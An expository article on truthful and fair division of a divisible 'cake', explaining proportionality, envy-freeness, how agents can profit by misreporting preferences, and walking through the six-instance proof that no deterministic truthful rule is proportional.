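# Truthful and fair division of divisible goods: the deterministic impossibility and the randomised envy-free rule

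## What do fairness and truthful reporting require when a good is divided?

Fair division is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies how people with equal claims to a good, but different tastes, can share it fairly. Some of this work concerns divisible goods, such as land, broadcasting time or hours on a shared computer, where a share can have any size. These goods are hard to divide when their parts differ. Two sisters who inherit a field may disagree about whether the riverbank or the orchard matters more, and splitting the field into two equal areas can easily give one sister everything she wanted and the other land she has no use for.

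The surveyor could ask the sisters what they want, but only they know the true answer, and each can misreport it to get a better share. An auction discourages exaggeration by making the high bidder pay. Here no money changes hands, so the surveyor can reward or discourage an answer only through how the field is divided. Can any method of turning answers into shares be fair to everyone and give nobody a reason to lie?

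### The cake

Researchers call the good a cake and represent it by the interval [0,1], so that 0.3 marks the place three tenths of the way along. The people or parties who want a share are the agents, numbered 1 to n. Agent i has a value density fᵢ, a function that is never negative, high over the parts the agent cares about and low over the rest. The agent's value for a piece X is the area under the density over that piece:

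Vᵢ(X) = ∫ fᵢ(x) dx, with x running over X.

The running example has two agents. Agent 1 likes every part of the cake equally, so f₁ = 1 everywhere and a piece is worth its length. Agent 2 wants only the first tenth, which has the cherries, so f₂ = 10 on [0, 0.1] and 0 elsewhere. The piece [0, 0.05] is worth 0.05 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2.

Valuing pieces by an integral assumes that values add up, so two pieces that don't overlap are together worth the sum of their separate values. This rules out an agent who needs two unbroken hours on the computer and has no use for shorter sessions. A single point is worth nothing, so it doesn't matter who gets the point where the cake is cut. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) also scales every density so that the whole cake is worth 1 to each agent. The scaling doesn't affect the fairness tests below, because they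 only compare an agent's values with that same agent's other values.

Both densities in the example are piecewise constant, meaning that they are constant on each of finitely many intervals. Most work on lying in cake division uses such densities. They can approximate most natural densities as closely as desired, and an agent can write one down in full as a short list of intervals and levels.

A rule, or mechanism, maps the agents' reports to an allocation. Each agent simultaneously reports a complete density, which may be false, and the rule returns non-overlapping pieces A₁, …, Aₙ. The pieces need not cover the whole cake, an assumption called free disposal that matters more than one would expect.

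### Two tests of a fair share

Hugo Steinhaus, the Polish mathematician who first posed the problem formally, proposed the older fairness test, proportionality. An allocation is proportional if each of the n agents gets at least 1/n of the total by their own valuation (Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ 1/n for every i). The newer test is envy-freeness. An allocation is envy-free if no agent values another's share above their own (Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every i and j). *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018) traces this test to Gamow and Stern in 1958 and to Foley in 1967.

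When the rule gives out the whole cake, every envy-free allocation is proportional. The n shares make up the entire cake, so their values to agent i add up to 1 and average 1/n. Agent i envies nobody, so their own share is worth at least as much to them as any other share, and therefore at least the average. Hence Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ 1/n.

Envy-freeness does not guarantee each agent a 1/n share under free disposal, which allows some of the cake to go to nobody. The shares may then add up to less than 1, so their average may drop below 1/n. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of throwing the whole cake away. No agent envies another, because they all hold nothing, but none receives a 1/n share.

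With two agents, a proportional allocation is always envy-free, with or without disposal, because an agent who has at least half the cake by their own measure cannot value the rest at more than half. This is not true for three agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value the cake uniformly and agent 3 wants only the last tenth. Agent 1 gets the first third, agent 3 gets the interval [0.9, 1], and agent 2 gets everything in between. By their own measures, agent 1 has exactly a third, agent 2 has about 0.57 and agent 3 has everything they want, so the allocation is proportional, but agent 1 envies agent 2.

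### What it takes for a rule to be truthful

A rule can use only the densities that agents report, so Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, call a rule proportional if its allocations are proportional according to those reports. They use an agent's true density to judge whether that agent gains by lying.

A rule is truthful, or strategy-proof, if an honest report is at least as good for the agent as any lie, whatever the other agents report. In game theory terms, honesty is a dominant strategy. This is a demanding condition because it must hold even when an agent has seen or correctly guessed everyone else's reports.

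Truthfulness and fairness are each easy to achieve without the other. A rule that always gives agent 1 the whole cake is truthful, since no report changes the outcome, but it is extremely unfair. With free disposal, a rule can also throw the whole cake away, which is truthful for the same reason and envy-free because every agent gets nothing. This is a good reason to state the fairness requirement as proportionality and ask whether a truthful rule can guarantee each agent at least 1/n of the cake's value, as that agent measures it.

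All of this concerns deterministic rules, where the same reports always lead to the same allocation. A randomised rule turns the reports into a lottery over allocations. A property holds ex ante if the expected shares satisfy it, and ex post if every allocation the lottery can produce satisfies it. For instance, giving the whole cake to one agent chosen uniformly at random is proportional ex ante but very unfair ex post.

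### How a cutter profits from a lie

In the familiar fair rule for two people, one cuts and the other chooses. Applied to reports, the rule cuts the cake at the point that splits it into two equal halves according to agent 1's report, gives agent 2 the side worth more according to agent 2's report, and gives agent 1 the other. Agent 1 gets half by their own reported measure and agent 2 gets at least half by theirs, so the rule is proportional and envy-free. Agent 2 cannot gain by lying, because a truthful report already gets them their preferred side of a cut they cannot move.

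Agent 1 can gain by misreporting. If both agents are honest in the running example, the cut falls at 0.5. Agent 2 takes the left half, which contains the entire first tenth, and agent 1 gets [0.5, 1], worth 0.5. Agent 2's half includes 0.4 of the cake that is worthless to agent 2 but valuable to agent 1. If agent 1 knows what agent 2 values, agent 1 can report a false density that moves the cut.

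| Cut falls at | Left and right piece, to agent 2 | Agent 2 takes | Agent 1 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 1 and 0 | left | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 and 0 | left | 0.9 |
| 0.051 | 0.51 and 0.49 | left | 0.949 |
| 0.049 | 0.49 and 0.51 | right | 0.049 |

Chen and colleagues use the lie in the second row, which puts the cut at the edge of the stretch agent 2 wants. Agent 1 does better still with a cut just past the middle of that stretch. To bring the cut to 0.051, agent 1 reports a density of about 9.8 on [0, 0.051] and about 0.53 on the rest, so that half the reported value lies in the first interval. Agent 1 can get at most 0.95, because any piece worth half to agent 2 must contain a length of at least 0.05 from the first tenth of the cake. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) uses the term "the cutter's Stackelberg value" for such a ceiling, the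 most a cutter can get when they know the chooser's tastes.

The last row shows why not everyone should try this. A cutter who misjudges the chooser very slightly drops from 0.949 to 0.049, and one who knows nothing about the chooser has good reason to cut honestly, since an equal cut guarantees them half whichever piece the chooser takes. Mossel and Tamuz, in *Truthful Fair Division* (2010), grant that cut-and-choose is honest in the sense that neither party needs to trust the other to be sure of half, but point out that the incentive to strategize remains. A chooser who expects the cutter to exploit their tastes may also misrepresent them.

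Siblings and business partners often know how the other values a good, and people who repeatedly divide the same kind of good can find out. Brânzei and Phillips study a cutter who may make several cuts, sorts the resulting intervals into two piles, and faces the same chooser over T rounds. If the chooser takes the pile they prefer every time, the cutter can keep the total shortfall from the Stackelberg value growing at only about the square root of T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

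People try to manipulate division procedures in practice, with mixed success. Kyropoulou and colleagues had 131 subjects divide eight cakes, with seven rounds per cake, against computer opponents that played honestly, and told the subjects the opponents' preferences in the last two rounds. Subjects manipulated each procedure at least half the time. As cutters in ordinary cut-and-choose, they envied the opponent in 7 percent of cases, which an honest cutter never does. About 80 percent of subjects made at least one move that could only hurt them, such as cutting further to the left just after the opponent had taken the right-hand piece.

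That last figure suggests a limit to what a truthful rule can achieve. Kyropoulou and colleagues also cite experiments in matching markets, such as the systems that assign students to schools, where people lied even though the procedure was truthful and so lying could not help them. A truthful rule removes the reason to lie, but people may not notice that it does.

Agent 2 would have had everything they wanted if agent 1 had been honest. Instead, agent 2 gets 0.51, though they still envy nobody. The difference went to agent 1, who had better information about the other agent. The guarantee to agent 1 also means little, because agent 1 has exactly half the cake only according to a density that agent 1 made up.

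### From Steinhaus to the impossibility theorem

Steinhaus formulated the problem in the early 1940s, while hiding from the Nazi occupation of Poland, according to *An Answer to Fair Division's Most Enigmatic Question*, in Communications of the ACM. He and his colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster wanted a method for more than two people, since cut-and-choose already worked for two. For decades afterwards, the main difficulty was finding fair allocations even when agents were honest. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor found a procedure for envy-free division among any number of agents in 1995, but it had no limit on the number of steps. Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found one with a limit in 2016, but even for two agents, the number of digits in that limit is itself a number with almost 20,000 digits.

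Chen and colleagues first raised the question about lying, in the dominant-strategy form used here, in a 2010 conference paper that preceded their 2013 article. They gave a deterministic rule for agents who regard each part of the cake as either wanted or worthless, but could not settle the case of piecewise-constant densities. For general densities they found a randomised rule, which Mossel and Tamuz also found independently. It divides the cake into n pieces that are each worth exactly 1/n to every agent according to the reports, then assigns the pieces by lot. Every outcome is envy-free, and no agent can raise their expected value by lying.

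Over the next decade several groups proved that deterministic rules cannot be both truthful and fair if they also meet some further condition, such as giving every agent a single unbroken piece. Biaoshuai Tao removed the extra conditions in 2021 and presented the result at a conference in 2022. He then extended it with Xiaolin Bu and Jiaxin Song in a paper published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They proved that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee each of two agents half the cake by that agent's own measure, even if both densities are piecewise-constant and positive everywhere, and even if the rule may throw cake away.

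Papers from 2026 build on that theorem. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) cites it as the standing result on deterministic rules and looks for randomised ones. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) considers the narrower case of two agents who each get one interval and always prefer a larger interval to any part of it. It also requires Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other allocation helps one agent without hurting the other. A truthful, envy-free and Pareto-efficient rule exists only if the point where an agent would cut the cake in half takes at most two different values across all the preferences the agent might have.

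## Why does equal splitting work for homogeneous goods but not for a cake?

The theorem that Bu and colleagues proved is about cakes and does not cover everything that people can divide. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) write in the introduction to *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* that truthfulness generally conflicts with the usual fairness tests unless money changes hands. Their survey of earlier work mentions a very simple exception for divisible goods, which is to give everyone an equal part of each one.

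### Fuel and machine hours

Equal splitting works for homogeneous goods because equal amounts of such a good are worth the same to an agent, and everyone knows where the good begins and ends before anyone reports their values. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are farmers who share 100 litres of fuel and ten hours on a harvester, and any hour suits them as well as any other. Agent 1 values all the fuel at 30 and all the harvester time at 70, while agent 2 values them at 60 and 40. An equal split gives each of them 50 litres and five hours. This is worth 15 + 35 = 50 to agent 1 and 30 + 20 = 50 to agent 2, which is half of each agent's total.

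The numbers 30, 70, 60 and 40 don't matter. Write vᵢ(g) for agent i's value for the whole of good g, and xᵢ(g) for the fraction of it that agent i receives. Agent i's share is then worth

Σ vᵢ(g) · xᵢ(g), summed over the goods.

Equal splitting gives each of the n agents 1/n of every good, so each agent receives 1/n of their total value, whatever their values are. The rule is therefore proportional. It is also deterministic, envy-free because the shares are identical, and truthful because no report changes anyone's share. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2024) uses this "equal division rule" as a starting point for lotteries over indivisible goods.

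Other rules for homogeneous goods are also truthful and envy-free. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* describes a family of them, adapted from research on betting, in which an agent's share of each good depends on how the agents' reports are scored. Equal splitting can also be inefficient, since the two farmers would both gain by trading fuel for harvester time. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, found a truthful rule that does better in many cases.

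The exception depends on every good being divisible. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that truthfulness and fairness conflict even when agents share only one divisible and one indivisible good.

Whether a good is homogeneous also depends on the agents' tastes. Harvester time is homogeneous only because the farmers don't care which hours they get. Chen and colleagues give the example of a shared computing server that each researcher finds useless at certain times, perhaps because an experiment is still running. Time on that server is a cake, even though the machine runs equally fast all day.

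### Turning a cake into a list of goods

An obvious way to extend equal splitting to a cake is to cut it into intervals that can each be treated as a homogeneous good. If the agents report piecewise-constant densities, the rule can cut the cake at every breakpoint, meaning every point where some agent's reported density changes. Each reported density is then constant on each interval, so equal lengths of an interval are worth the same to any one agent. The rule splits each interval into n equal lengths and, to be deterministic, always gives agent 1 the leftmost length, agent 2 the next, and so on.

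In the running example, where agent 1 likes the whole cake equally and agent 2 wants only the first tenth, the only breakpoint is at 0.1. Agent 1 gets [0, 0.05) and [0.1, 0.55), and agent 2 gets [0.05, 0.1) and [0.55, 1]. Each agent values each share at exactly half of the whole cake. Chen and colleagues call such a division a perfect partition, and their randomised rule assigns the shares by lot.

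Neither agent can gain by lying here. Agent 1 cares only about length and receives half the length of every interval, wherever the cuts fall. Agent 2 wants only the beginning of the cake and always receives the right half of an interval, which is never worth more to them than the left half. Someone who tested the rule only on this example could easily conclude that it was truthful.

### The hidden breakpoint

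Now suppose agent 1 has a density of 1 on [0, 0.5) and 0.5 on the rest, so the whole cake is worth 0.75 to them, and agent 2 has a density of 1 everywhere. This is the two-agent case of an example that Bu and colleagues use to show that the rule is not truthful.

If agent 1 is honest, there is one breakpoint, at 0.5. The rule splits each half of the cake in two and gives agent 1 the left part of each, [0, 0.25) and [0.5, 0.75). Agent 1 values these pieces at 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, which is half of its value for the whole cake, 0.75.

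If agent 1 instead reports a density of 1 everywhere, the breakpoint at 0.5 disappears, because agent 2 doesn't report one there either. The rule then treats the whole cake as a single good and gives agent 1 its left half, [0, 0.5). That piece is worth 0.5 to agent 1, two thirds of its value for the whole cake. No other lie does better, because agent 1 gets half the cake's length whatever it reports, and [0, 0.5) is the most valuable half.

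The lie works because the order is fixed, so agent 1 knows in advance that their part of every interval will be on the left. If agent 1 reports the breakpoint honestly, the rule gives them equal lengths of the better and worse halves of the cake. If they leave it out, they get the whole better half instead.

The size of the gain follows from this trade. Suppose agent 1's density is p on an interval of length a and q on the next interval, of length b, and agent 2 reports no breakpoint inside that stretch. If agent 1 hides the breakpoint between the two intervals, they gain a length of min(a, b)/2 from the first and give up the same length from the second. Their value therefore changes by

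(p − q) · min(a, b) / 2.

In the example, the change is 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125, the difference between 0.5 and 0.375. It is positive when the density drops at the breakpoint and negative when the density rises. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) states that agent 1 should delete a breakpoint if their value is higher on its left side.

The gain can be much larger. If the agents in the running example swap numbers, the one who wants only the first tenth takes the left part of each interval. By hiding the breakpoint at 0.1, this agent gets [0, 0.5), which contains everything they want, instead of half of the cake's value to them. The lie also works with more agents. In the general version of the example, with n agents, agent 1 has a density of 1 on the first 1/n of the cake and 0.5 on the rest, and everyone else values the cake uniformly. Hiding the breakpoint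 raises agent 1's share from 1/n of their total value to 2/(n + 1), or from a ninth to a fifth with nine agents.

This lie is safer than the cutter's lie in cut-and-choose, because agent 1 needs no information about agent 2. Agent 1's density never rises from left to right, so they value the left half of any interval at no less than half of the whole interval. Whatever agent 2 reports, agent 1 gets at least half the cake by their own measure if they lie, and exactly half if they are honest.

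The lie doesn't hurt an honest agent 2 either, because agent 2's own breakpoints are always among the cuts. Agent 2's density is therefore constant on every interval, and they receive exactly half whatever agent 1 reports. Both agents can even do better by both lying than by telling the truth, which is the opposite of what a truthful rule should achieve. If agent 2's density is 0.5 on the left half of the cake and 1 on the right, and both agents report uniform densities, then each gets the half they prefer, worth two thirds of their total. If only one of them hides the breakpoint, the other's report still includes it and both get exactly half.

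Changing which part of each interval goes to whom only changes which agents can profit from lying. For example, if agent 1 gets the middle half of every interval and agent 2 gets the two outer quarters, an agent 1 who wants only [0.25, 0.75) can hide both ends of that stretch. Agent 1 then gets all of it if agent 2 reports a uniform density. Bu and colleagues instead vary the order of the agents, either by drawing it at random, which removes the gain in expectation, or by rotating it from one interval to the next, which makes the lie risky for an agent who doesn't know the others' breakpoints.

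### Who decides what counts as a good?

The farmers couldn't do anything like this, because nothing they reported could turn the fuel and the harvester time into a single good. On a cake, the reports determine the list of goods. Bei, Chen and colleagues, in *Cake Cutting*, point out that agents who lie about their breakpoints can move the boundaries between goods, add new goods or merge existing ones. They write that positive results about homogeneous goods therefore do not carry over to cakes.

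Under the interval-splitting rule, an agent can gain by lying only if the lie hides a true breakpoint. Moving a breakpoint does this too, since it amounts to hiding it and adding another elsewhere. Adding a breakpoint where the agent's density is constant achieves nothing, because both parts are still worth the same per unit of length. Misreporting the height of the density achieves nothing either, because the rule uses only the positions of the breakpoints.

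Equal splitting ignores the agents' reports and is still fair for homogeneous goods, but a rule that ignores reports can be unfair for a cake. Suppose the rule always gives agent 1 the piece A₁ and agent 2 the piece A₂. This is truthful, but if agent 1 values only A₂, they get nothing they value. Requiring agents to be hungry, meaning that they give positive value to every part of the cake, barely helps. If the two pieces have equal length and agent 1's density is 0.01 on A₁ and 1 on A₂, agent 1 gets about 1 percent of the cake's value by their own measure.

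Cutting the cake more finely doesn't solve the problem. The designer could divide it into a thousand thin strips and give the odd-numbered ones to agent 1 and the even-numbered ones to agent 2. But if agent 1 values only the even-numbered strips, which is a valid piecewise-constant density, they get nothing they want. Bu and colleagues also mention a rule that fixes two allocations in advance and uses the reports only as votes between them. This rule is truthful too, but it can leave an agent with a piece they consider worthless.

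One fixed division of fuel is a perfect partition whatever the farmers' tastes, because neither farmer can want only the litres that went to the other. A cake with piecewise-constant densities also has a perfect partition for every set of tastes, but the partition depends on those tastes. To find it, the designer needs information about the agents, which the agents themselves supply.

### Breakpoints that everyone knows

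Equal splitting works again if the designer already knows where the breakpoints are. Suppose two researchers share a server, and everyone knows that their values for server time can change only on the hour. Each hourly slot is then a homogeneous good, because a researcher may value the 9 o'clock slot highly and the 3 o'clock slot not at all, but values every minute within a slot equally. The rule can give one researcher the first half of every slot and the other the second half without asking them anything, and it is truthful, proportional and envy-free. In the same way, if the breakpoint at 0.5 in the earlier example is public, agent 1 gets [0, 0.25) and [0.5, 0.75) whatever they report.

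The public list has to contain every true breakpoint, because a missing one can reduce an agent's value. Extra breakpoints do no harm. For example, suppose a researcher can't use the 10 o'clock slot until their experiment ends at 10:30. If they always get the first half of the hour, they get nothing useful from that slot.

Even with a complete list, the rule has a practical drawback because it makes n − 1 cuts in every interval. Five people sharing a day of 24 one-hour slots would need 96 cuts and each get 12 minutes at a time. Hartman and colleagues make the same complaint about it, especially when piecewise-constant densities approximate smoother ones and therefore have many breakpoints.

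If the true densities are smooth, the designer may not need to know any breakpoints. Suppose everyone knows that no density changes by more than L per unit of length, and that each agent values the whole cake at 1. Cut the cake into cells of width w, and give agent 1 the left half of each cell and agent 2 the right half. The density at a point in one half of a cell differs by at most L·w/2 from the density at the matching point in the other half. Each half has length w/2, so the two differ in value by at most L·w²/4, and each is worth at least half the cell's value minus L·w²/8. There are 1/w cells, so an agent's total shortfall is at most L·w/8. With L = 2 and 100 cells, each agent is sure to get at least 0.4975 of the cake, and lying cannot change the allocation. A piecewise-constant density can jump by any amount, so no single L covers all such densities. However fine the cells are, an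 agent could value only the halves that go to the other agent.

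## Why can no deterministic truthful rule be proportional on a cake?

The hidden-breakpoint lie defeats one particular rule, and a designer has many others to try. A rule could rearrange the agents from interval to interval, cut the cake into patterns too intricate to anticipate, throw cake away whenever the reports look suspicious, or search billions of allocations for one that makes honesty pay. Chen and colleagues left open whether anything of the kind could work for piecewise-constant densities. Bu and colleagues proved that nothing does:

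*No deterministic rule for dividing a cake is both truthful and proportional. This holds even if there are only two agents, both have piecewise-constant densities, both are hungry, and the rule may leave part of the cake unallocated.*

Each condition in the second sentence should make the rule easier to design. Two agents are easier to satisfy than ten, limits on the agents' densities leave fewer cases to handle, and being allowed to discard cake gives the rule more allocations to choose from. The theorem is stronger because it holds even under these conditions.

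The proof assumes that a truthful and proportional rule exists and works out what it must do in six instances, where an instance is a pair of densities, one for each agent. Only one allocation is possible in each of the first five instances, and none is possible in the sixth.

### The menu behind a truthful rule

For any fixed report by agent 2, the pieces that agent 1 can get by varying their own report form a menu. Agent 2's report alone determines the menu, and agent 1's report selects a piece from it. The rule is truthful for agent 1 exactly when an honest report always gets them the piece they value most on the menu. The same holds for agent 2, with the roles swapped.

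If agent 2 reports the same density in two instances, agent 1 chooses from the same menu in both, so whatever agent 1 gets in one is also available in the other. The allocation in one instance therefore restricts the allocation in the other.

The table sets out the six instances. Each list of four numbers gives the heights of a density on the pieces X₁₁, X₁₂, X₂₁ and X₂₂, each of length 0.25. The rule determines where these pieces lie, but it helps to picture them as the four quarters of the cake from left to right. X₁ consists of X₁₁ and X₁₂, and X₂ consists of X₂₁ and X₂₂. The cells show what agent 1 gets, and agent 2 gets the rest.

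| Agent 1's density | Agent 2: 1, 1, 1, 1 | Agent 2: 0.05, 0.05, 1, 1 | Agent 2: 0.95, 0.05, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Instance 1: X₁ | Instance 2: X₁ | Instance 5: X₁ |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | – | Instance 3: X₁₁ and X₂₁ | – |
| 1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 | – | Instance 4: X₁₁ and X₂₁ | Instance 6: no allocation works |

Instances in the same row differ only in agent 2's report, and instances in the same column differ only in agent 1's. The table uses 0.05 where Bu and colleagues write ε, a small positive number. The densities aren't scaled to make the whole cake worth 1, but this doesn't affect the proof.

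### Instances 1 and 2: the rule commits itself to two halves

In Instance 1 both agents have a density of 1 everywhere, so each values a piece at its length. Proportionality requires each agent to get a length of at least 0.5, and the cake has a length of 1, so each gets exactly 0.5. This step doesn't use truthfulness. Let X₁ be agent 1's share and X₂ be agent 2's share. The rule may divide the cake into any two halves, but because it is deterministic, it must give the same X₁ and X₂ whenever it receives these reports. The other five instances rely on this fixed choice.

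In Instance 2, agent 1 is unchanged, while agent 2 has a density of 0.05 on X₁ and 1 on X₂. Agent 1 still needs a length of at least 0.5, which leaves at most 0.5 for agent 2. If agent 2 falsely reports a density of 1 everywhere, the rule receives the same reports as in Instance 1 and gives agent 2 X₂, which they value at 0.5. Since the rule is truthful, agent 2 must also get a value of at least 0.5 by reporting honestly. Their density is never above 1 and equals 1 only on X₂, so the only piece of length 0.5 or less that is worth this much to them is X₂ itself. Agent 1 then needs all of X₁ to get half of the cake's value.

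Agent 2 gets 0.5 out of a possible 0.525, while agent 1 gets exactly half. Agent 1's menu in the middle column matters more for the next two instances. An agent who cares only about length gets 0.5 from this menu, so no piece on it can be longer than 0.5, or the agent would lie to get that piece.

### Instances 3 and 4: the halves become quarters

In Instance 3, agent 2 keeps the same density, while agent 1 has a density of 0.5 on X₁ and 1 on X₂, so both agents prefer X₂. The whole cake is worth 0.75 to agent 1 and 0.525 to agent 2, so a proportional rule must give them shares worth at least 0.375 and 0.2625, respectively. In Instance 2, agent 1 values only length and would falsely report the Instance 3 density if doing so brought a share longer than 0.5.

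Suppose agent 1 gets a length a from X₁ and a length b from X₂. Then

- a + b ≤ 0.5, because nothing on the menu is longer than 0.5;
- 0.5a + b ≥ 0.375, because agent 1 needs half of the cake's value;
- 0.05(0.5 − a) + (0.5 − b) ≥ 0.2625, because agent 2 does too, and can get at most what agent 1 doesn't.

Halving the first line and subtracting it from the second gives 0.5b ≥ 0.125, so b is at least 0.25. Could it be more? Write b = 0.25 + x. Agent 2 has then lost x of the part they love, and it takes 20 times as much of X₁ to make up for it, so the third line becomes a ≤ 0.25 − 20x. Agent 1's value is then at most

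0.5(0.25 − 20x) + 0.25 + x = 0.375 − 9x,

which falls short of 0.375 unless x is zero. So b is exactly 0.25, and the first two lines then fix a at 0.25 as well. Agent 1 gets half of X₁ and half of X₂. Agent 2 needs everything else to reach 0.2625.

The four quarters are the parts of X₁ and X₂ that each agent gets in Instance 3. Agent 1 gets X₁₁ from X₁ and X₂₁ from X₂, and agent 2 gets X₁₂ from X₁ and X₂₂ from X₂.

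Both agents could do better than this allocation. If agent 2 gave agent 1 all of X₁₂, which is worth 0.0125 to agent 2 and 0.125 to agent 1, in return for a length of 0.1 from X₂₁, agent 1's value would rise from 0.375 to 0.4 and agent 2's from 0.2625 to 0.35. But agent 1 would then hold a length of 0.65, and agent 1 in Instance 2 would lie to get it, so a truthful rule cannot include this trade.

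In Instance 4, agent 2 is unchanged, and agent 1 has a density of 1 on X₁₁, 0.05 on X₁₂, 0.1 on X₂₁ and 0.05 on X₂₂. Agent 1 could falsely report the density from Instance 3 and get X₁₁ and X₂₁, which are worth 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275 to them. A truthful rule must therefore give them at least 0.275 when they report honestly. Nothing on the menu is longer than 0.5, and X₁₁ and X₂₁ together are the most valuable piece of that length. So agent 1 gets exactly those two quarters, and agent 2 again needs all the rest.

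The 0.1 on X₂₁ breaks a tie. If agent 1 valued X₂₁ at only 0.05 per unit of length, any other quarter would be as good as X₂₁ to combine with X₁₁, and the allocation would not be unique.

In Instance 4, agent 2 values almost nothing but X₂ and gets only half of it, while the other half goes to an agent who values it little. Agent 2 would report a different density if that brought them more of X₂.

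### Instances 5 and 6: nowhere left to go

In Instance 5, agent 1 again has a density of 1 everywhere, while agent 2 has a density of 0.95 on X₁₁, 0.05 on X₁₂ and 1 on X₂. Agent 1 needs a length of at least 0.5, so agent 2 gets at most 0.5. Agent 2 could get X₂, worth 0.5, by falsely reporting their density from Instance 2. As before, no other piece of that length is worth as much to agent 2, although X₁₁ comes close at 0.95 per unit of length. A truthful rule must therefore give X₂ to agent 2 and X₁ to agent 1.

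These five allocations are all proportional, and no agent can gain by making a report that leads to another of the five instances. Truthfulness and proportionality conflict when agent 1 from Instance 4 is paired with agent 2 from Instance 5.

In Instance 6, a truthful rule cannot give X₁₁ to agent 1 and the other three quarters of the cake to agent 2, even though this division would be proportional. Agent 1 cares mostly about X₁₁ and would get 0.25 out of 0.3. Agent 2 likes X₁₁, X₂₁ and X₂₂ about equally and would get 0.5125 out of 0.75. Each would get more than two thirds of the cake by their own measure. But agent 2 in Instance 4, who gets 0.2625 by reporting honestly, could get the same three quarters by reporting the density from Instance 5. Those three quarters are worth 0.5125 to them, almost twice as much.

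A truthful rule can therefore give agent 2 a length of at most 0.2625 from X₂ in Instance 6. In Instance 4, agent 2 values X₂ at 1 per unit of length, so it would gain from the lie there if lying got it more than that.

In Instance 6, however, agent 2 values the whole cake at 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.75, so proportionality requires that they receive at least 0.375. At most 0.2625 of this can come from X₂, so at least 0.1125 must come from X₁. All of X₁₂ is worth only 0.0125 to them, so at least 0.1 must come from X₁₁. Since they value X₁₁ at 0.95 per unit of length, they must receive a length of at least 0.1 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105 from it.

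Agent 1 gets at most 0.145 of the quarter they care about. Getting all of the other three quarters would add only 0.0125 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.05, for a total of about 0.195. This bound is loose because it counts X₁₂ for both agents.

But agent 1 can do better by falsely reporting a density of 1 everywhere. The rule then receives the reports of Instance 5 and gives them X₁, which they value at 0.25 + 0.0125 = 0.2625. No allocation can meet all of these requirements, so no such rule exists.

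For a general ε, the calculation of Bu and colleagues gives agent 1 at most

(1 + 2ε) / (8 − 8ε) + ε

in Instance 6, when truthfulness requires at least (1 + ε)/4. With ε = 0.05 these come to 0.195 and 0.2625. As ε shrinks towards zero they approach one eighth and one quarter, and any ε up to 0.1 leaves a gap.

A share worth 0.195 would be fair to agent 1 in Instance 6, because half of their total is only 0.15. The rule fails there because agent 1 can get more by lying.

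### Where three simple rules break down

Any deterministic rule for two agents has to go wrong somewhere in these six instances, and different rules go wrong in different places.

The interval-splitting rule, which gives agent 1 the left half of every interval between breakpoints, fails at Instance 2. When both densities are uniform, agent 2 gets the right half of the cake. If agent 2 truthfully reports caring mostly about the right half, this adds a breakpoint at 0.5, so the rule splits each half separately and agent 2 gets only 0.2625. Agent 2 would get 0.5 by reporting a uniform density instead.

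Cut-and-choose passes Instance 2 but fails Instance 3. Suppose agent 2 takes the right-hand piece when both are equally good, so that X₁ is the left half in Instance 2. In Instance 3, agent 1 has a density of 0.5 on the left half and 1 on the right half, so it cuts at 0.625. Agent 2 takes the right-hand piece, which leaves agent 1 a length of 0.625. In Instance 2, where agent 1 values the whole cake uniformly, it can therefore report the Instance 3 density and get 0.625 instead of 0.5.

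The third rule gives the left half to agent 1 and the right half to agent 2 whatever they report, so nobody can manipulate it. It also fails at Instance 3, but on fairness, because agent 1 needs 0.375 and values the left half at only 0.25.

### What each assumption contributes

The proof needs a deterministic rule in its first step, where the rule fixes one particular pair of halves. If a coin toss decided who got which half in Instance 1, agent 2 could still report a density of 1 everywhere in Instance 2, but would get X₂, worth 0.5, only half the time, and X₁, worth 0.025, the other half. The expected value is 0.2625, which is half of agent 2's total, so an honest report that guarantees half is already as good. The rule therefore need not give agent 2 all of X₂, and the proof cannot continue to the later instances.

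The proof uses truthfulness to compare two reports by one agent while the other agent's report stays fixed. Bu and colleagues point out that, for a cake, this form of truthfulness is equivalent to requiring only that honesty be the best policy when everyone else is honest. Any report agent 2 makes could be honest, so if honesty is agent 1's best policy against every honest opponent, it is also their best policy against every report. In each step of the proof, the agent who considers a lie faces an honest opponent.

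The theorem requires proportionality rather than envy-freeness because a rule that discards the whole cake is envy-free. It also implies that no deterministic truthful rule that must hand out the entire cake is envy-free.

Restricting the densities to piecewise-constant ones makes the theorem stronger. A rule that accepts a wider class of densities must also handle these, so it fails on the same six instances, none of which uses a density with more than three different levels. The impossibility may not hold for a narrower class, because the rule may never receive the reports used in the proof. For example, if the designer knows that every agent's density rises from left to right, truthful envy-free rules exist. The proof doesn't apply there because agent 1's density in Instance 4 goes down, up and down again.

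The question is interesting only with at least two agents. Results for larger groups, and for rules that may give an agent slightly less than half, take further work.

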